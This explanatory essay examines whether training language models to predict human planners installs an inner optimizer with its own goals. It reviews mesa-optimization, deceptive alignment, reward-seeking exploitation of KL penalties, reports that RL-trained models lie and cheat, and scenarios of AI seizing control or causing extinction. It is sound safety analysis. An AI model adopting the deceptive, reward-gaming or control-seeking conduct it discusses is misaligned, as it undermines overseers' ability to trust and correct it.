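# Does predicting agents accurately require simulating or becoming an optimizer?

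## The argument and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it to predict a very large amount of writing, most of it by people, many of whom were trying to get something done, such as fixing a program or persuading a landlord to make a repair. One argument in AI safety holds that the best way to predict someone who plans is to do their planning. If so, a network that predicts planners well must contain a planner, and a network that contains a planner may itself be one, possibly with goals that nobody gave it.

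The main sources are two essays by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) and *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), along with a 2019 paper and a 2025 reply. The paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, supplied much of the vocabulary. The reply is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. People have long hoped that an AI that only answered questions would be safe because it would not be trying to do anything, and Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 essay to argue against that hope. If the argument is right, a system trained purely to predict is less safe than it seems.

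### Next-token prediction

A token is the unit of text that a language model predicts, a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *gpt oss* documentation describes models that choose among 201,088 tokens and that OpenAI trained on trillions of tokens of text. At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its score at that position, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the author actually wrote.

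Suppose a sentence begins "She turned the key in the", and treat whole words as tokens. A predictor gives "lock" a probability of 1/2, "door" 1/4 and "ignition" 1/8, and spreads the remaining 1/8 over everything else. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if the next word is "lock", 2 bits if it is "door" and 3 bits if it is "ignition". A predictor that spread its probability evenly over 201,088 tokens would have a loss of about 17.6 bits whatever came next.

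This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. If writers in this position continue with "lock" three times in four and with "door" otherwise, a predictor that states exactly those odds loses 0.81 bits on average. One that splits its probability evenly loses 1 bit. One that puts 99% on "lock" loses 1.67 bits on average, because it loses 6.6 bits whenever the word is "door". A predictor therefore does best by stating the true odds, but some loss remains wherever the text so far does not determine what comes next. The text may also leave an author's unstated goal undetermined.

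The loss also measures compression. An ideal code uses exactly as many bits for each token as the predictor's loss on it, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the basic training of OpenAI's models as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so an average loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens.

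Training lowers the loss through small corrections, a process called gradient descent. As Cohen and Hutter describe it, the procedure feeds the network a context from the historical record, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives slightly more probability to what actually came next. The network's prediction method is the cumulative result of these corrections, and nobody writes it by hand.

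Predictors trained like this are still improving, and lately faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used figures that Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models to calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The test text was OpenAI's own code, held back from training, and code is among the most purposeful kinds of writing. But a falling loss is compatible with many different mechanisms. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, using Anthropic researchers' study of how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents the relevant counts along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Knowing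 the loss function would not have been enough to infer this mechanism, and it is not enough to tell whether a network plans.

Companies train their models further before release, partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. This training might produce planning for reasons unrelated to prediction, but the argument here concerns only prediction.

### The forward pass

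A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers in sequence. Calculations within a layer run in parallel, but a calculation that needs another's result has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the network can complete in a row in one pass. A language model writes by running one pass, picking a token from the resulting probabilities, adding it to the text and running again.

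Yudkowsky points out that a person can spend an hour writing a rap battle, while the network has to predict it on the fly, with perhaps 200 serial steps for each token (his loose guess for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote). The network has to fit any planning the writer did in that hour into those steps, or predict the results of that planning some other way.

### Planning, search, optimizers and goals

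Planning means choosing actions by working out which of them lead to a goal. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of someone who picks a chess move to win a game, so that they can win a tournament, rent a car with the prize money and drive to the supermarket for milk. This is planning even though the goal is many steps away from the move. Search is planning by explicitly examining possible sequences of actions and comparing their outcomes. A chess program searches when it tries out its own moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those replies.

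Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that selects among options by how well they score on an objective it represents internally. The definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization. The optimizer was the person who went through possible designs until one worked. Good performance does not show that a system is an optimizer, since a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following simple rules, without comparing any outcomes.

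Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings with low loss. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer. The two optimizers may have different objectives. In their example, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and it will behave the same way in either case until it enters a maze with blue doors and other objects in red.

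A network might forecast what a person will do by internally searching over that person's options and scoring them by that person's objective. Such a network fits the definition awkwardly. It certainly performs optimization, but its own outputs are probabilities, and nothing in this description implies that it chooses them for their effects. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and much of the dispute over predictors concerns cases that this leaves unclear.

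We also need to distinguish representing a goal from pursuing one. A system represents a goal if it holds information about what some agent aims at, and pursues a goal if it selects its own outputs because of their expected effect on that goal. For example, a detective who has worked out which painting a burglar wants represents the burglar's goal accurately while pursuing a different goal, such as catching the burglar.

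### The walker in the maze

Suppose a person is walking through a hedge maze to a destination. An onlooker on a tower can see all the hedges and the path walked so far, but doesn't know the destination. Before each step, the onlooker assigns a probability to every direction the walker could take. The onlooker's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the direction the walker then takes. The walker stands for an author, the onlooker for a language model, each step for a token, and the path so far for the text the model has been given.

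An onlooker can predict the walker's next step in different ways. One onlooker might consider each place the walker could be heading for, work out which step would lead there, and give less weight to destinations that don't fit the path so far. Another might have watched a few hundred walkers and noticed that people seldom double back and mostly keep to their general direction. In both cases, a forecast of "left" is scored but doesn't move the walker, and the onlooker has no destination in the maze.

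Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes nearly the reverse situation, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but is justifiably sure that the car will reach the airport, because the friend wants to get there and is competent enough to do so. Someone who knows a planner's goal can therefore predict the outcome while knowing almost nothing about the route. This matters for language models because next-token loss measures how well they predict each step of the route, so knowing only the destination would reduce the loss very little.

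### Four steps

With these terms the argument comes to this:

1. Agents who plan write much of the text that language models learn from.
2. The most accurate predictor of such text computes what the planner computes.
3. So training on such text installs planning in the predictor.
4. So the predictor is an optimizer, or has goals.

One can accept each step of the argument without accepting the next. Few would deny that planners write a great deal of text, but how much their planning affects any single token is a separate question. An author with an elaborate plan still has to spell, close brackets and put the verb where English grammar requires it, and a predictor can get all of that right without modeling the plan. Even when a plan does determine the next word, as when a chess player writes down a move, the predictor may be able to arrive at the same word by a different method.

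That possibility depends on an ambiguity in step 2. "Computes what the planner computes" may mean that the predictor reaches the same answer, or that it uses the same kind of procedure. A player might choose a tic-tac-toe move by trying every continuation, and a predictor with a short list of rules would name the same move without trying any. Accuracy requires only the same answer, but the conclusion that training installs planning also requires the same kind of procedure. The argument therefore needs a reason why, for hard enough cases, no other procedure would work or be as efficient.

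Even if the most accurate predictor plans, training may not produce it. Gradient descent finds only models that small corrections can reach from a random starting point, within a fixed number of layers. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. A large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves predictions, and until then gradient descent does not favour it. Whether training can overcome this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of planning.

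The last step has a mild reading and a strong one. On the mild reading, an optimization process runs somewhere in the network. This follows almost by definition from step 3 if the planning involves comparing options. The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* (2022) uses the strong reading. It defines a consequentialist as a system that pursues its objective like an expected utility maximizer, choosing whatever has the best average result by its own standard, and that considers every route to that objective, including manipulative outputs and hacking its own hardware. A predictor would be dangerous in itself only if something like the strong reading were true, and planning inside the predictor does not establish that without a further premise about what the planning is for.

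People who hold the inner optimizer view think that predicting planners well creates an optimizer inside the predictor, and that this optimizer may come to steer the predictor. They accept all four steps of the argument, including something like the strong reading of the last step.

The contained planning view is that a predictor can run planning as a subroutine without pursuing the goals it plans for, just as the onlooker can work out someone else's way through the maze. Its defenders, including Cohen and Hutter, can accept the first three steps of the argument but reject step 4, the claim that planning inside the predictor gives the predictor goals.

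On the shortcut view, goals, habits and patterns are mostly enough to predict planners, so the predictor need not run their planning. Defenders of this view reject step 2 of the argument, which says that accurate prediction requires the planner's own computation. If they are right, there is little reason to expect training to install a planner in the predictor.

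## The view that predicting planners creates an inner optimizer

Yudkowsky stated the core of this view on Twitter in January 2023. He wrote that if you can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (another name for planning), "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Cohen and Hutter reproduce the sentence in their list of references.

Yudkowsky offered this as a clearer version of his 2008 argument against question-answering AIs. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, the 2008 argument was that a very good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, that those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and that most goals are easier to achieve after taking control of the world. In the 2023 sentence, he argues that people plan, so anything that simulates them closely enough has to be able to plan too, however it manages its own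 thinking.

### An ability to plan

The claim is hard to dispute when the predictor truly simulates the planner. If a program can write out every line a careful student would write when dividing any two numbers, it can do long division, because the answer is on the last line. Likewise, a program that reproduces a planner's reasoning on unfamiliar problems can solve those problems. But the claim doesn't cover predictors that reach the same answers without simulating.

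Yudkowsky's sentence also describes only an ability. Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument adds a second step, in which the planning subroutine finds that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and so takes control. They object mainly to that step, arguing that computing a plan does not carry it out.

Step 3 of the argument is only that the network contains an ability to plan. The stronger claim is that this planning comes to steer the whole network. Even the weaker claim matters in practice, because anyone who can prompt the model may be able to use that ability.

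Hubinger and colleagues made a similar but heavily hedged argument in a short passage on human modelling in 2019. People often act as optimizers, so reasoning about people will probably involve reasoning about optimization. A system that can do this is "likely also capable of reusing that same machinery to do optimization itself", which would make it a mesa-optimizer. They add that it "might be the case" that predicting human behaviour requires running a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives for preferring one decision to another. They conclude that tasks that don't benefit from modelling humans seem less likely to produce mesa-optimizers than tasks that do. They also point out that a task can benefit from modelling humans without being about people. If people generated the training data, as they do with text, a model of people is a good starting point for predicting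 it.

The passage reports no experiment. Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical considerations because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The passage also doesn't explain what would make a network that can reuse machinery actually do so. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the network itself, and they explicitly warn against reading it as a small agent that emerges inside the network. Its objective is whatever criterion it uses to select among possible outputs. A network could therefore contain excellent planning on behalf of the people it predicts and still select its outputs by some other criterion, such as accuracy.

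Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page in the book's online supplement, gives the example of a model predicting the next word of a medical report. The report has described a patient's confusion and tremors and is about to state the ammonia level in the patient's blood. The doctor who wrote the report only had to write down the result, but the model has to guess it from the symptoms. If the model gives 70% to "elevated" and 20% to "normal", and the next word is "normal", training slightly weakens whatever in the network favoured "elevated". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that after enough such corrections, the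 model diagnoses some conditions better than most doctors.

This is an argument for the modest claim, but its example is medicine rather than planning. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude planned more than one word ahead, which is more relevant because it concerns planning directly. They conclude that training on human text does not limit a model to human abilities. They do not argue there that predicting text gives a model goals, so the strong claim needs further support.

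### A search with a slot for its goal

One argument from the modest claim to the strong one starts with the inputs a planning procedure needs, which Cohen and Hutter list as a goal, the available actions and an account of how those actions affect the world. In their example, the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. If the procedure is general, it works the same way whatever the goal is, so a predictor could use a single goal-conditioned planner, meaning one that takes the goal as an input, for every author it has to predict. Similarly, an onlooker who knows how to find a route through the hedge maze to the fountain can use the same method to find a route to the gate.

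Such a procedure isn't tied to the goals of the person being predicted. Some alignment researchers hope to exploit this. *The Best Way to Align an LLM* argues that a language model trained on enough human writing will learn what people value along with everything else about them. To then make an agent care about those values, it argues, "we just need to retarget the search". But if developers can change the goal deliberately, further training or an unusual input might change it by accident.

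This could happen through prediction alone only if training first produced a general planner. A network might instead learn separate machinery for each kind of behavior, such as one part that works only for predicting chess players and another that works only for predicting people's letters to their landlords. It would then have no shared planner that could be given a new goal.

Something other than the author would also have to determine the planner's goal. This is difficult during training, because planning for the wrong goal usually gives the wrong forecast, and gradient descent then corrects whatever put that goal there. A goal of the network's own could survive only if it rarely affected the forecasts. The planner's other inputs would have to change as well, because changing the goal alone would only make the forecast worse. When the network predicts a tenant, the planner evaluates the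 tenant's possible actions and their effects on the landlord. To steer the network, it would have to treat the network's own outputs as the actions and work out their effects on the world.

### Reuse wherever it lowers the loss

Training itself might put the planner to other uses. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that "gradient descent reinforces whatever works, regardless of its provenance". Suppose a network has developed a planner to predict people, and planning would also help it choose which calculations to make in a limited number of layers. Changes to the weights that connect the planner to this second task would lower the loss, so training would keep them. With enough such connections, planning might direct much of what the network does.

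Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training should favour a network that optimizes for itself. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Training can supply P bits in total, and there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network's response to each situation. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of optimization of its own every time it runs. The total optimization applied to each situation is then

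(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all N situations, but the network can apply all x of its own bits to whichever situation arises. Adding one bit to x is therefore worthwhile as long as it requires fewer than N bits from training. Suppose it requires 50. With 10 situations, those 50 bits could instead provide 5 bits of tuning for each, which is better than the one bit gained. With 10,000 situations, they would provide only 0.005 bits each, so building the optimizer is much better.

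Hubinger and colleagues' model assumes that situations have nothing in common, which is a poor fit for text. A request to a landlord and a request to a bank share their grammar, politeness and most of their strategy, so tuning for one also helps with the other. The extreme variety of human writing is therefore weaker support for the inner optimizer view than the model seems to imply, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model. The computation available when the network runs also limits how much optimization it can do. If training penalizes running time, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to favour rules of thumb worked out in advance. They thought that many models of the time would consist mostly of such rules, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

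Another difficulty for the strong claim is that next-token training scores only accuracy, and a forecast has no effect on text already written. If training reuses a planner because this lowers the loss, the planner serves to improve the current forecast. To acquire a goal about the outside world, the network would have to learn an objective that merely coincided with accuracy during training, as red things coincided with doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. This could happen, but training that directly scores each forecast makes it less likely than training that scores the distant results of a long series of actions.

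### Planning without human limits

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes how a system that imitates human decisions could go wrong even if the planner inside it doesn't take control. Developers can turn a predictor into an imitator by having it do what it predicts a person would do next. Any mistake in its model of human planning then becomes a mistake in its behavior.

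Krueger argued that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions, if it tends towards simple explanations, should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, including the planning. But it will probably get some of that process wrong. For example, a person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or may care only up to a point about getting more of something, and the model may learn to plan without these limits. Such a planner would probably adopt instrumental goals, such as gaining money or influence, which help achieve almost any other goal. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that the approximation might be good enough for its mistakes to be harmless, and that developers could choose kinds of model that are unlikely to plan.

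Cohen and Hutter state the intuition more sharply than Krueger does. "Accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", because the human version also has to specify how people get tired, overlook things and stop when the result is good enough. An imitator biased toward simple explanations might leave out those limits. Without them, the best way to accomplish X typically involves gaining control over humanity so that nothing can interfere.

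They reply that a predictor clever enough to make such plans would also notice that people don't make them. No human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of success. Someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who seizes control of humanity to get the wording right. The human action might happen to be optimal in a few contexts, but a predictor has to account for its whole dataset, and it would be cumbersome to suppose that people act like perfect planners in those contexts and like ordinary people in the rest. Developers could not easily remove the evidence that people act suboptimally by training only on optimal actions, since people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

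Some invented figures show why this reply is strong. Suppose it takes 300 bits to specify the human limits. Suppose that in one decision out of a hundred, a model with the limits gives the person's actual choice a probability of 1/2, and a model without them gives it 1/100. The model without limits loses an extra 5.6 bits on each of those decisions. After 54 of them, or about 5,400 decisions in all, it has lost more than the 300 bits it saved, and language models train on trillions of tokens.

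A defender of Krueger can answer that this works only for limits that show up in the data. Krueger's own example is a missing time horizon, which is a much smaller error than perfect planning. Someone who looks six months ahead and someone who looks sixty years ahead will usually write the same next word when ordering a sandwich or fixing a program. If the two hardly ever differ in the training text, learning the right horizon barely reduces the loss, and the network might behave differently from a person in a situation where the horizon matters. Cohen and Hutter consider the possibility that a model settles on a near neighbour of the correct explanation. They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced algorithm will probably make any small change that improves the fit. This is convincing when there is such an improvement to find, but it doesn't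 cover cases where both explanations fit the training data equally well.

Another answer is that a network might acquire general planning fairly suddenly and only later learn the habits and restrictions of human planning. In between, its planning might be less limited than any person's. This would be dangerous only if the planner became very capable before it learned the restrictions, and either developers used the model at that stage or the planner somehow persisted through the rest of training.

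Cohen and Hutter seem to have the stronger argument for a fully trained predictor given ordinary inputs. Human writing describes many people who seek money or power in human ways, so it contains a lot of evidence about the limits that matter most. Krueger's argument still has some force for situations very unlike anything in the training text, where neither side can say much about what the network has learned.

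### Prediction or reinforcement learning

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that the main danger comes from reinforcement learning, not prediction. He thinks that learning to predict human text is a large part of why language models have mostly behaved well. He still expects superintelligence to be ruthless and kill everyone unless researchers find new alignment methods.

In his account, pretraining (the initial training on text) turns observations directly into behaviour. If people write a certain word in a certain context, the model learns to write that word in that context, whether or not this serves any purpose of its own. People, by contrast, need a motive to copy what they see others do. If you see Ahmed standing in a queue, you can learn that he wants ice cream and that queueing is how to get it, but you have a reason to join only if you already want ice cream or want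 to fit in. When a pretrained model produces kind words, the most likely explanation is that people in similar circumstances write kind words, and most of them are not hiding a plan to betray anyone.

Byrnes estimates that language models get 99% of their competence from imitating humans. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model asked for a difficult proof will get it right: 10^-50 before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and later training about 8. But this scale favours pretraining, since someone who needed the proof would care far more about the change from 0.1% to 30%.

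Byrnes argues that the later stages of training don't make treachery less common. Training on feedback encourages nice behaviour, but it can't distinguish behaviour that will stay nice from behaviour that will turn treacherous when an opportunity arises, so it leaves the ratio between them about where pretraining put it. He expects reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to make treachery more common, because it rewards success by any means. As partial evidence, he cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

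In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that only two things can explain impressive achievements by an AI. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms produce this, and Byrnes considers it ruthless by default. The other is imitation of humans, which is not ruthless by default because most humans are not. He mentions Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* as a more pessimistic view that he does not accept. Yudkowsky argues that predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if a network did it by thinking as people do. If he is right, a network's kind output is weaker evidence that the network itself is kind.

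In the comments on Byrnes's 2026 post, one reader objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so competence may no longer come mostly from imitation. The reader also asks whether a model could imitate how humans invent things, including their social instincts, without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replies that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new field, but can't imitate the learning itself well enough to keep inventing new fields. He thinks open-ended learning would need some objective to keep it on track, and that pursuing this objective would gradually dilute what the model learned from human text. This reply is partly a forecast about what imitation can achieve, and his claim that ruthlessness comes from selecting for results could be right even if the forecast is wrong.

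If Byrnes is right, the planning in Claude that Yudkowsky and Soares cite isn't clear evidence for the inner optimizer view, because planning in a released model may have come from reinforcement learning. To test whether prediction alone produces a planner, researchers need to study networks trained only to predict.

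## The view that a predictor can run planning without sharing its goals

On the contained planning view, even if training on human text produces a planner, we would still know little about what the predictor will do, because the planner works on other people's problems and only supplies answers to the rest of the network. Cohen and Hutter give the fullest defence of this view. They reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine that takes over the whole system.

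Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a very bad imitator, and training to imitate people works against such obvious differences from human behavior. They conclude that anyone who expects this outcome needs an unusually careful argument for it.

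### Making a plan and carrying it out

Cohen and Hutter call Yudkowsky's 2023 argument the Rational Subroutine Argument. They object mainly to its second step, in which the planning subroutine takes control of humans to achieve its ends.

In their example, a subroutine receives the goal of manufacturing computers, the available keystrokes and a model of what those keystrokes do. It might work out that the best plan is to email a chip supplier, pay a deposit and book a factory, and it would return the keystrokes for doing this. At this point, nobody has sent an email or paid any money. The plan is only a set of values in a computer's memory, which a predictor can use to estimate what a person with this goal will type next. Something would have to send the emails for any computers to be made, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to think that any part of the predictor does so.

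A subroutine could carry out one kind of plan just by returning it, because writing an answer into memory is a physical event. If the available actions were to write values into those same memory locations, and the subroutine had a model of how each value would affect the outside world, its plan would take effect as soon as it finished. Cohen and Hutter accept that this could be dangerous. But the argument for expecting a planner in the network is that the network has to predict people, and people choose what to type, say or buy, not what the predictor's memory contains. A planner given these actions and this model as inputs would not be imitating anyone, so the need to imitate people can't explain why it would receive them.

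This seems to be a good reply to the argument as Yudkowsky stated it, but it leaves open whether the dangerous inputs could arise for some other reason. For example, training might reuse the planner to manage the network's own calculations.

### Ordinary planning and all-out optimization

Cohen and Hutter also argue that "means-end reasoning" covers two very different kinds of planning. One is human planning, which they describe as a bit lazy but of pretty high quality. The other is optimal planning, which uses every resource anyone could ever reach. The first step of Yudkowsky's argument, that the imitator contains a planner, is plausible for human planning, since a predictor of people has to account for it. The second step requires optimal planning, because only an optimal planner would conclude that making computers requires control over humanity.

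Training would correct a planner that ignored human limits, as Cohen and Hutter argue in their reply to Krueger. For example, a purchasing manager who needs more computers asks for quotes and complains about delivery dates, but doesn't send the messages it would take to seize the chip industry.

However, a network could predict the manager by finding a much better plan than the manager would and then working out how a tired person with other things to do would fall short of it. Its forecasts would be human-like, but it would contain a superhuman planner. Cohen and Hutter's point limits what a good imitator does, but it may not limit what someone could get out of the network by other means, such as further training.

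### A planner that manages the predictor

In Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, the planner directs the predictor's attention rather than imitating people. Cohen and Hutter ask in reply what information such a planner would need about the effects of its choices.

Cohen and Hutter compare two models the decision-maker might have. In the simpler one, each choice affects the current calculation, the calculation produces a prediction, and nothing after that matters. The other also covers how the decision-maker's choices could affect the Earth, perhaps by making the hardware malfunction. Both models fit everything that has happened in training, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect on the outside world until it produces an output. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the decision-maker to use the simpler model and never consider acting on the world.

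Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model requires extra machinery, even if a good predictor already models the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Predicting what a computer will do is different from predicting what would happen if it did something else. A planner needs the second kind of prediction, which requires machinery to connect its hypothetical choices to a model of the Earth. This machinery might be fairly small in a network that already models computers well, but training on a fixed set of texts does little to reward developing it.

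A more difficult case is a planner that predicts well during training only so that it can pursue another goal later. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) called this deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter point out that a deceptive imitator would still need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to approve that part's answer every time, which takes no intelligence. Using the planner's parameters for something else, such as spotting exceptions, would improve the predictions, so gradient descent should gradually erode the planner. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. It is harder to make if the same parameters do both jobs.

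### When the output is connected to tools

In the computer-manufacturing example, the plan is harmless because nobody sends the emails. But developers now routinely connect language models to email accounts, web browsers and command lines. If a model predicts the email a person would send, and software sends whatever the model writes, the software carries out the plan even if the model contains no inner optimizer and the planner receives no odd inputs.

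A model's predictions can affect the world without tools, since many human plans consist entirely of words. If a model accurately predicts a fraudster's next message and the intended victim reads it, the message may work just as well as if the fraudster had written it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the characters a model plays from the simulator that produces them, and say the simulator has no goals of its own. But they add that when role-play can affect the world, through a user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot".

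Cohen and Hutter can still say that the plan will be human-like. They discuss a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen in which a model treats its recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it. They reply that a human author wouldn't know how to take over the world, so the character's actions would fail even if someone connected the author's keyboard to the internet. The same would be true of a model that imitates the author.

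They can no longer make their more basic objection, that nothing carries the plan out. Human-like plans can also do a lot of harm. People commit fraud and sabotage, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's thesis, which is only about extinction, but it matters to anyone who hoped that a predictor would be safe from lesser harms too.

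Cohen and Hutter's opening observation is also less convincing when people have powerful tools. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their paper, one commenter objected that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they could. Another replied that most people lose interest in more wealth at some point, and that few people given $10 million would take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The first commenter answered that many people would want the $10 trillion if they could get it, but agreed that imitation learning is probably safe, mainly because it seems unlikely to produce godlike powers. The objection seems right about control, but it is weaker against the claim that very few people would want humanity to die out.

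A model's actions may also be less human-like than its predictions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, discuss what happens when the people in the training data relied on information that the model can't see. An accountant might type an account number after checking it against a paper invoice. A model acting as the accountant has no invoice, but it may type a number anyway and then make a mistake that a real accountant wouldn't, by treating that number as evidence that someone checked it.

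### When reinforcement learning starts from a predictor

The models that companies connect to tools have usually also been trained with reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty for departing too far from the original predictor, hoping that the model will not do anything a person wouldn't do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) explain a problem with this approach. A good predictor has to be uncertain about new situations, and a system that seeks reward can exploit that uncertainty.

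They prove this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, one can write a second program that behaves identically until some event first occurs, and from then on does whatever gets the most reward. Until that event, the two programs fit the data equally well, and the predictor can give the first more weight only because it is shorter.

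Suppose, for illustration, that the second program is 100 bits longer than the first. The predictor then gives it at least 2^-100 as much weight. A predictor acting alone would almost never behave like the second program. But the usual penalty measures, in bits, how much evidence the model's actions give that they did not come from the predictor. Switching to the reward-seeking behaviour adds only about 100 bits to the total penalty. Spread over a million tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, so the penalty would have to be very strict to prevent the switch.

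More training data would barely help, because the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly with data than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with reinforcement learning. They found that the fine-tuned model exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviours, with results they called bad but not catastrophic.

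So a predictor with no goals of its own may fail to restrain a system that has acquired goals. This limits how much reason the contained planning view gives to expect safety from models that developers train further, but it doesn't count against the view as a claim about predictors.

### Planners who are not human

Cohen and Hutter assume that people generated the data. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a predictor that has to predict other AI systems. They expect that a pure predictor would not, for example, turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

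A model might predict such an agent even when nobody asks it to. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if a prompt asks for research better than people are likely to produce, the model may infer that an AI wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 continue an article titled "The future of AI", and the model ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, since they note that the model's additional training may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

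Hubinger and colleagues' most worrying example is asking a model for a complete solution to the alignment problem, with the solution dated one year in the future. Human researchers are unlikely to solve the problem that quickly, so the model might assign a higher probability to a malign superintelligence having written the document to manipulate its readers, and produce its best guess at such a document. This would be dangerous even if the model weren't superintelligent, just as we wouldn't trust advice from a human researcher who was trying hard to say what a malign superintelligence would say. Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking models to predict human work in situations where no AI is involved.

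Cohen and Hutter's point that a plan is not an action applies equally to AI and human planners, but people who ask for a solution to alignment intend to act on the answer. Their other point no longer holds in general, because better-than-human planning can help predict a chess program and might help predict other AI systems whose writing reflects such planning. This may matter little if the text comes from models that mostly imitate people.

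The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that a predictor might treat non-human planners as the source of its data even when all of it came from humans. Intelligent beings elsewhere could broadcast copies of the data, hoping that some predictor would model them as the data's source, and then insert a few false outputs at chosen moments to influence our world. Christiano considers this argument possibly correct rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose which world to copy from some range of important and exploitable worlds, so it would be simpler to explain the data as coming directly from a world in that range, without the beings.

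### Whether prediction is an easy goal to learn

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) also argue separately that training on prediction is less likely than other training to produce unwanted goals. They still accept much of the inner optimizer view's starting point. They reject the idea that a highly capable language model is just a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting agents like humans "should require some degree of optimization".

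They then ask what goal an accurate predictor could have. An agent with a goal other than prediction would either sacrifice accuracy to pursue it or predict well as a means to it, which is deceptive alignment. So they compare honest predictors with deceptive agents by description length, counting only the bits needed beyond a good model of the world. A goal of satisfying human preferences needs many bits, because the network must specify what counts as a human preference. A deceptive agent could have a much simpler goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, and work out during training what its overseers wanted. But predicting the next token is also a very simple goal, so deception has much less of an advantage over honest prediction.

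Two other features of prediction support this view. The loss doesn't directly reward a model for caring about the distant future, and a model gains relatively little from understanding that it is a model in training. In a comment on the paper, Jacob Pfau questioned the second claim, arguing that developers select training text carefully and that a model might predict better if it understood how they select it. Hubinger replied that this understanding helps, but less than it does in reinforcement learning.

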